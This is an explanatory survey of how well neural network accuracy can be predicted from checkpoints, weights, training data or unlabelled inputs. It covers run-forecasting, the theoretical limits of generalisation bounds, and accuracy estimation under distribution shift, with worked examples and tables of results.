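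A developer could instead test each checkpoint on fewer questions. The researchers compared the probe with a 2% sample, and on MMLU the probe's error was 1.6 points, against 3.2 for the sample. A 2% sample seems too small for a fair comparison. By the paper's timings, using the probe on 50 checkpoints takes about 11 hours including preparation, and in that time a developer could run 28% of the ordinary test on every checkpoint. For MMLU, 28% is almost 4,000 questions, which gives a standard error of at most 0.8 points. The probe has a clearer advantage when the developer wants to test hundreds of checkpoints.

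### Forecasting which runs will finish best

Developers often train many candidate networks and keep only the best, so stopping weak runs early can save a lot of computation. But a run that is behind partway through training may finish ahead. In one collection of 192 ResNets, Kendall's τ between current and final rankings was 0.81 at epoch 10 but only 0.55 at epoch 50, before rising again towards the end.

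In *Nowcasting Future Performance for Population Pruning in Survival-of-the-Fittest Training*, Städeli, Meynent and colleagues (2026) use completed runs to fit a model that forecasts final accuracy from a checkpoint. At regular intervals they rank the active runs by forecast, keep a fixed share and stop the rest. They tested this on recordings of finished runs, so they knew how well each stopped network would have done. The table gives the average accuracy lost, in percentage points, by keeping the best survivor instead of the best network in the original group.

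| Runs ranked by | ResNets and vision transformers (3 collections) | Small convolutional networks (6 collections) |
|---|---|---|
| Current accuracy | 6.43 | 0.51 |
| Forecast from accuracy and loss so far | 0.51 | 0.40 |
| Forecast from weight statistics | 0.18 | 0.60 |
| Forecast from both | 0.17 | 0.54 |

Forecasting helps a great deal in the first group, where final accuracies vary widely. The accuracy and loss records alone provide most of the improvement. Adding weight statistics removes two thirds of the remaining loss. Weight statistics alone work almost as well, and they need no held-out labels at the time of the forecast. Among the small convolutional networks, the best candidates are so similar that ranking by current accuracy is good enough.

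The weight statistics may partly reflect hyperparameters, since the ResNets differ mainly in width. Städeli and colleagues acknowledge that they still need a baseline that uses only the configuration.

The savings in training epochs were large but varied with the collection and the stopping schedule. They ranged from 45% to 79% in one set of tests on Tiny ImageNet ResNets, from 58% to 72% in another on CIFAR-10 ResNets, and from 89% to 92% for vision transformers under aggressive schedules. These figures come from particular settings and forecasting models, so not all of them correspond to the average loss of 0.17 points. Any ranking rule would save the same number of epochs on the same schedule, so the main benefit of a better forecast is that it makes stopping runs early safer.

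The savings exclude the compute needed for forecasting. Calculating simple weight statistics takes negligible compute compared with an epoch of training. Completing the training runs used to fit the forecasting model takes far more, since even the 192 Tiny ImageNet networks required 19,200 epochs. The method therefore suits a laboratory that repeatedly trains similar networks and has kept its old checkpoints.

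## What the weights and the training data cannot determine

Some limits on these predictors would remain even with unlimited computation and full access to the training data. Held-out accuracy depends on the correct labels of new examples, which neither the weights nor the training set contains. Every prediction therefore requires an assumption about how those labels relate to the weights or the training data.

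### The same weights on a reversed task

A network that classifies photographs of cats and dogs with 100% accuracy would have 0% accuracy if the labels were swapped, so that "dog" was the correct answer for every cat and vice versa. Its weights would be the same, so a predictor that uses only the weights would give the same estimate in both cases. More generally, a network with accuracy a on a two-class task has accuracy 1 − a when the labels are swapped, so any single estimate is wrong by at least |a − ½| on one of the two tasks.

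Weights-only prediction relies on the assumption that the weights come from successful training on labels that mean the same thing as the test labels. People do not normally train a network on one task and then use it on the reverse, and training on the swapped labels would have produced different weights.

Many measures could not detect a violation of this assumption. Suppose a two-class network answers "yes" when its output is above zero. Multiplying the weights and bias of its last layer by −1 reverses every answer. The path norm does not change, and neither does any weight spectrum, because (−W)ᵀ(−W) = WᵀW. If the original network is always right, the changed one is therefore always wrong but has the same tail exponent and free energy.

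### Ten inputs, five of them seen

Training accuracy would expose the reversal, but it cannot determine accuracy on new inputs. Suppose there are only ten possible inputs, each labelled "yes" or "no", and the training set contains five of them. The other five labels can take 2⁵ = 32 combinations. If all 32 are equally likely, any answer to an unseen input is right in 16 of them, so every network has an expected accuracy of 50% on the unseen inputs, even one with wide margins and a flat minimum. A training-data predictor gives the same output for all 32 combinations, because the weights and the training examples do not change.

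This argument doesn't apply to real tasks, because their labels follow patterns. Suppose the inputs are the numbers 1 to 10, and the labels switch from "no" to "yes" at most once. The training set contains 1 and 3, labelled "no", and 5, 7 and 9, labelled "yes". These examples determine the label of every unseen input except 4. A network that fits them and whose outputs also switch only once therefore gets at least four of the five unseen inputs right.

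For photographs, the assumptions are vaguer ones, that similar images usually have the same label and that training tends to find networks that treat similar images alike. The marginal-likelihood bound that Zhang and Louis use as a reference covers part of this, because it measures how well the architecture suits the training labels.

All 32 combinations fit the five training examples equally well, so those examples cannot confirm that the labels switch only once. Evidence for such a pattern has to come from another source, such as the held-out accuracies of a collection of models.

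### What fresh labels add

A held-out sample makes assumptions about patterns unnecessary. Suppose someone fixes a network and then draws m labelled examples independently from the source. Hoeffding's inequality states that

P(|measured accuracy − true accuracy| ≥ t) ≤ 2 exp(−2mt²)

With 10,000 examples, the right-hand side is 0.05 at t = 0.0136, so the measured accuracy is within 1.36 percentage points of the true accuracy with 95% confidence. With 1,000 examples, the margin is 4.29 points. The formula does not depend on the network or the task. Its margins are wider than those calculated from the standard error because they hold for any true accuracy.

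The guarantee fails if the examples come from the wrong source or if the developer used them to choose the network. If the developer chose from k networks that were all fixed in advance, replacing the factor 2 with 2k corrects for the choice. For the best of 100 networks, the margin grows only to 2.04 points. This correction doesn't work if the developer keeps changing the networks in response to their scores.

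Training accuracy breaks the second condition because training chooses the weights to fit those same examples. Applying the same correction to every network that training might have produced gives a margin too large to be useful. A million 32-bit weights have 2^32,000,000 possible settings, so with 50,000 training examples the margin is about 15, while accuracy cannot exceed 1.

### Bounds that cover many networks at once

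Theorists usually shrink this margin by considering a smaller set of networks, such as those with small norms. The general method is called uniform convergence. It looks for an ε such that, with high probability over the training sample,

|true error − training error| ≤ ε for every network in the set

The earlier finding that norm bounds can rise as the training set grows comes from *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning* (Nagarajan and Kolter, 2019). In training on m MNIST examples with a batch size of 1, two such bounds grew at least as fast as m^0.68, while test error fell in proportion to m^(−0.43). The bounds did better with larger batches.

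They then considered the smallest set that could still give a valid bound, which contains only the networks that training produces on typical samples from one source. Even this set can be too large. Their simplest example is a linear classifier whose inputs have two parts.

1. The signal part is 2yu, where the label y is +1 or −1 and u is a fixed vector of length 1/√m. The noise part is random, has a squared length of about 32, and has far more coordinates than there are training examples.
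2. Training takes one step from zero, which adds up the training inputs, each multiplied by its label. The signal weights become 2mu, and the noise weights become the sum of the labelled noise.
3. The signal then contributes 2mu · 2yu = 4y to the score of any example. The noise contributes about 32y on a training example and almost nothing on a new one.

| Example | Signal | Noise | Score in favour of the correct label |
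|---|---|---|---|
| New | 4 | About 0 | About 4 |
| Training | 4 | About 32 | About 36 |
| Training, with its noise reversed | 4 | About −32 | About −28 |

The classifier labels nearly all new examples correctly but misclassifies every training example when the noise in those examples is reversed. Because the noise is symmetric, the reversed training set is exactly as likely to be drawn as the original. A uniform convergence bound can exclude a small share of unlucky training sets, but it must exclude the same ones for every network, and different networks fail on different training sets. Nagarajan and Kolter prove that the bound is therefore at least 1 − ε, even when every network considered has a test error below ε.

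The same effect appeared in a ReLU network with 100,000 hidden units, trained to separate points on two spheres, of radius 1 and 1.1, in 1,000 dimensions. Moving each training point straight across to the other sphere and switching its label produced a set that the network misclassified entirely, even with 60,000 points.

The result applies to bounds that limit the difference between the errors in both directions, and to training without explicit regularisation such as weight decay. Ordinary image networks are only conjectured to behave this way. Zhou, Sutherland and Srebro (2020), in *On Uniform Convergence*, also reply that a small change to the method can make it work. They explain good generalisation in a noisy linear regression problem by bounding the error of only those predictors that fit the sample perfectly. The same restriction would remove the damaging case above, because the classifier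 does not fit the reversed sample.

### Estimates that must work for every task

Gastpar and colleagues prove a limit on any estimate of the true error computed from the trained network and its training set, however the estimate is derived. If the VC dimension is at least twice the number of training examples, no such estimate can reliably come within about 1/8 of the true error for every training algorithm and every data source.

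Suppose there are ten possible inputs, each with one of two labels, and a network fits the five training examples. If it also matches the true labels of the other five, its error over all ten inputs is 0. If its answers on those five are unrelated to the true labels, its expected error is 25%. The network and the training set can be identical in both cases, so an estimate based only on them must be the same for both, and it misses one of the two values by at least 12.5 percentage points. With many more inputs, half of them used for training, nearly all labellings unrelated to the network's answers give an error close to 25%, so the problem is not limited to a few tasks.

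Knowing the training algorithm can help. If an algorithm ignores its data and always returns the same network, Hoeffding's inequality applies to the training examples, so training error is an excellent estimate of error on new data. For algorithms that do learn, Gastpar and colleagues prove a trade-off. If a collection of tasks is too varied for any algorithm to learn completely from the available examples, an algorithm that learns some of the tasks well cannot have a generalisation bound that is tight over the whole collection. This holds when samples from the tasks it learns look enough like samples from the others.

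The paper illustrates this with functions from arithmetic modulo 11, any two of which agree on only one input in 11. The learned function's error is therefore either 0 or about 91%. For the natural algorithms the paper studies, no estimate has more than about a 60% chance of being within 45 percentage points of the true error, compared with 50% for a random choice between the two values.

Gastpar and colleagues think a theorist can avoid this problem either by stating which data sources a bound is meant for or by making assumptions about the algorithm that rule out the trade-off. They believe their first theorem covers norm and sharpness bounds for large networks, but accept that others may disagree.

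#### Stability and other later work

*Which Algorithms Have Tight Generalization Bounds?* (Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proves that a tight bound exists if the algorithm is stable enough on the tasks in question, meaning that its loss hardly changes when several training examples are removed. The paper also proves that certain preferences among functions make an algorithm unstable and rule out a tight bound. Whether a tight bound exists depends on how much the true loss can still vary once the training sample is known. The loss can vary a great deal if all 32 labellings are possible, but only a little if the labels switch only once. The paper leaves open what happens when the training set is much larger than the square root of the VC dimension but much smaller than the VC dimension itself.

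A stability measure has to depend on the data to be useful for predicting generalisation. Valle-Pérez and Louis point out that uniform stability cannot reflect how the data affect generalisation, because it must hold for every dataset. The Inception network had a generalisation gap of 90 points when trained on random labels, so a bound that is the same for every dataset must be at least that large for true labels too. *Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds* (2026) instead uses formal verification to measure stability for a particular algorithm and dataset. The method needs a fixed number of training runs, and gives an informative bound only if the verifier can confine the possible weights to a bounded region.

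Other recent bounds are less general in different ways. *PAC-Chernoff Bounds* (2023) derives a bound that is tight for any model that fits its training data perfectly, but the formula depends on the distribution that generated the data, which a user does not know. *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory* (2024) proves that some of its bounds cannot be improved for all algorithms at once, although tighter ones may exist for particular algorithms. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) points to bounds that become tighter as networks grow. *How good is PAC-Bayes at explaining generalisation?* (2025) adds to doubts about whether tight PAC-Bayes bounds explain why a network generalises.

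### Why rankings can still be useful

A measure that always overestimated the generalisation gap by 30 points would be a poor estimate but would rank networks perfectly. The theorems also cover tasks without any pattern, whereas a model collection contains a few real tasks. A measure that works well on photographs can therefore fail on arbitrary labellings.

Ranking networks by how well they generalise also requires assumptions, because two networks that give the same answers on the training set differ only on unseen inputs. In a two-class task, reversing the labels of the inputs on which they disagree reverses which network is better. Experiments on collections of models test whether a measure picks the better network for certain tasks and training methods, and the stress tests of norms show that changing the optimiser can easily change the result. Zhang and Louis therefore recommend using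 such measures as diagnostics for comparing networks, not as practical guarantees.

### When the data source changes

A hospital may buy a network trained on images from another hospital's scanner. The network's weights and training data do not specify where people will use it, so they cannot determine its accuracy there. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) tested a score that compares a network's consistency with its accuracy on clean images. The score was almost unrelated to the later drop in accuracy on shifted CIFAR-10 images (rank correlation 0.09, p = 0.78). These figures imply that the experiment included only about a dozen networks, so it could have missed a moderate relationship.

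Unlabelled inputs from the new source help, but *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proves that they are not enough to determine accuracy there without assumptions about what has changed. Suppose a classifier diagnoses an illness whenever a patient has a certain symptom. At the first hospital, half the patients are ill, and 90% of the ill and 30% of the healthy have the symptom, so the classifier is 80% accurate. At the second hospital, 36% of patients have the symptom, which is consistent with at least two accuracies. If the symptom is as common among the ill and among the healthy as at the first hospital, then 10% of patients are ill and the classifier is 72% accurate. If instead patients with the symptom, and patients without it, are as likely to be ill as at the first hospital, the classifier is 83% accurate.

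| What is the same at both hospitals | Accuracy at the second |
|---|---|
| The risk of illness for patients with the symptom, and for those without it | 83% |
| How often ill patients have the symptom, and how often healthy ones do | 72% |

Statisticians call the first case covariate shift and the second label shift. The unlabelled data are identical in both, so collecting more would not show which one applies. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) proves a similar limit for methods that output a set of possible labels, but notes that guarantees are still possible under restricted kinds of shift.

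#### Confidence

A classifier gives each possible answer a probability, and its confidence is the probability of the answer it chooses. The simplest estimate of accuracy is average confidence on the new inputs, but modern networks are usually overconfident. *Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions* (2021) gets better estimates from the change in average confidence between the old data source and the new one.

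Garg and colleagues use a threshold instead.

1. On labelled validation examples from the old source, find the confidence level that makes the share of examples below it equal to the error rate.
2. On the new inputs, count the share below the same level. This is the predicted error rate.

If the network gets 10% of the validation examples wrong, the threshold is the value that 10% of all validation examples fall below. If 25% of the new inputs fall below that threshold, the predicted accuracy is 75%.

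Another method trains two networks that differ only in their random seed and estimates the error rate as the share of new inputs on which they disagree. The table gives the average error of three estimates, in percentage points. The threshold here applies to entropy, which measures how evenly the network spreads its probabilities. The last column gives the number of random labelled examples from the new source needed to estimate accuracy as well as the threshold method does, if the true accuracy were 50%, the hardest case.

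| New source | Average confidence | Disagreement | Threshold | Equivalent labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs, collected again | 6.0 | 6.2 | 0.8 | 2,500 |
| Amazon product reviews | 2.4 | 17.9 | 1.6 | 630 |
| Satellite images | 12.8 | 5.7 | 2.7 | 220 |
| CIFAR-10 with artificial corruption | 11.9 | 6.6 | 3.9 | 110 |
| Living things, familiar kinds | 10.5 | 9.9 | 4.2 | 90 |
| Living things, new kinds | 26.1 | 23.5 | 11.4 | 12 |
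| Non-living things, new kinds | 29.9 | 29.6 | 18.3 | 5 |

The threshold method is the best in every row, and in the first row it works as well as labelling thousands of examples. In the last two rows, where the categories are the same as in training but contain new kinds of animal or object, labelling a dozen examples would work as well as the threshold method or better.

#### Disagreement between networks

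Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, found a way to check whether an estimate is likely to work. They tested large groups of networks on data from an old and a new source. When accuracy on one source was a nearly linear function of accuracy on the other, after a standard rescaling, agreement between pairs of networks followed almost the same line. On satellite images, the slopes were 0.952 for accuracy and 0.954 for agreement. Measuring agreement needs no labels, so a user can fit the agreement line and use it to estimate accuracy on the new source from accuracy on the old one.

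Where the line held, the average error was at most 2 points. It did not hold on images of cancer tissue from different hospitals, where R² was only 0.23 for agreement and 0.26 for accuracy. A user without labels could at least have taken the low R² for agreement as a warning. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) extended the method to fine-tuned versions of large pretrained models. The relative error was about 2% on newly collected CIFAR-10 photographs but 15% on corrupted ImageNet images, even after the researchers excluded the corruptions for which agreement correlated poorly.

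Disagreement is a poor guide to error when networks make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) describes two language models from different companies that were both wrong on about 22% of the questions in one benchmark. They gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of those questions, so counting disagreements would miss nearly all of these errors. More accurate models also tended to share more errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%.

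#### Rare classes and unusual data

Recent methods improve the estimates for particular kinds of change. Networks tend to be overconfident on common classes and underconfident on rare ones, so a single correction for all classes can give the right overall accuracy and still misjudge how many cases of a rare disease the network finds. Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, correct each class separately and combine several confidence scores. Over 6,572 test settings, this reduced the estimation error by 43% on real-world classification tasks and by more than half on tasks that label each pixel of an image. They mainly consider changes in how people record the data, such as a different scanner.

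*Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) uses the combined predictions of two models in place of the missing labels. Considerable errors remain, so the method adds a threshold like that of Garg and colleagues. Methods developed on images and text may also need changes for other data. *When does distribution shift break graph neural networks calibration?* (2026) studies networks that classify the nodes of a graph, where a change in a node's neighbours also affects its prediction. A confidence correction based on estimated accuracy overshot on two of the paper's datasets.
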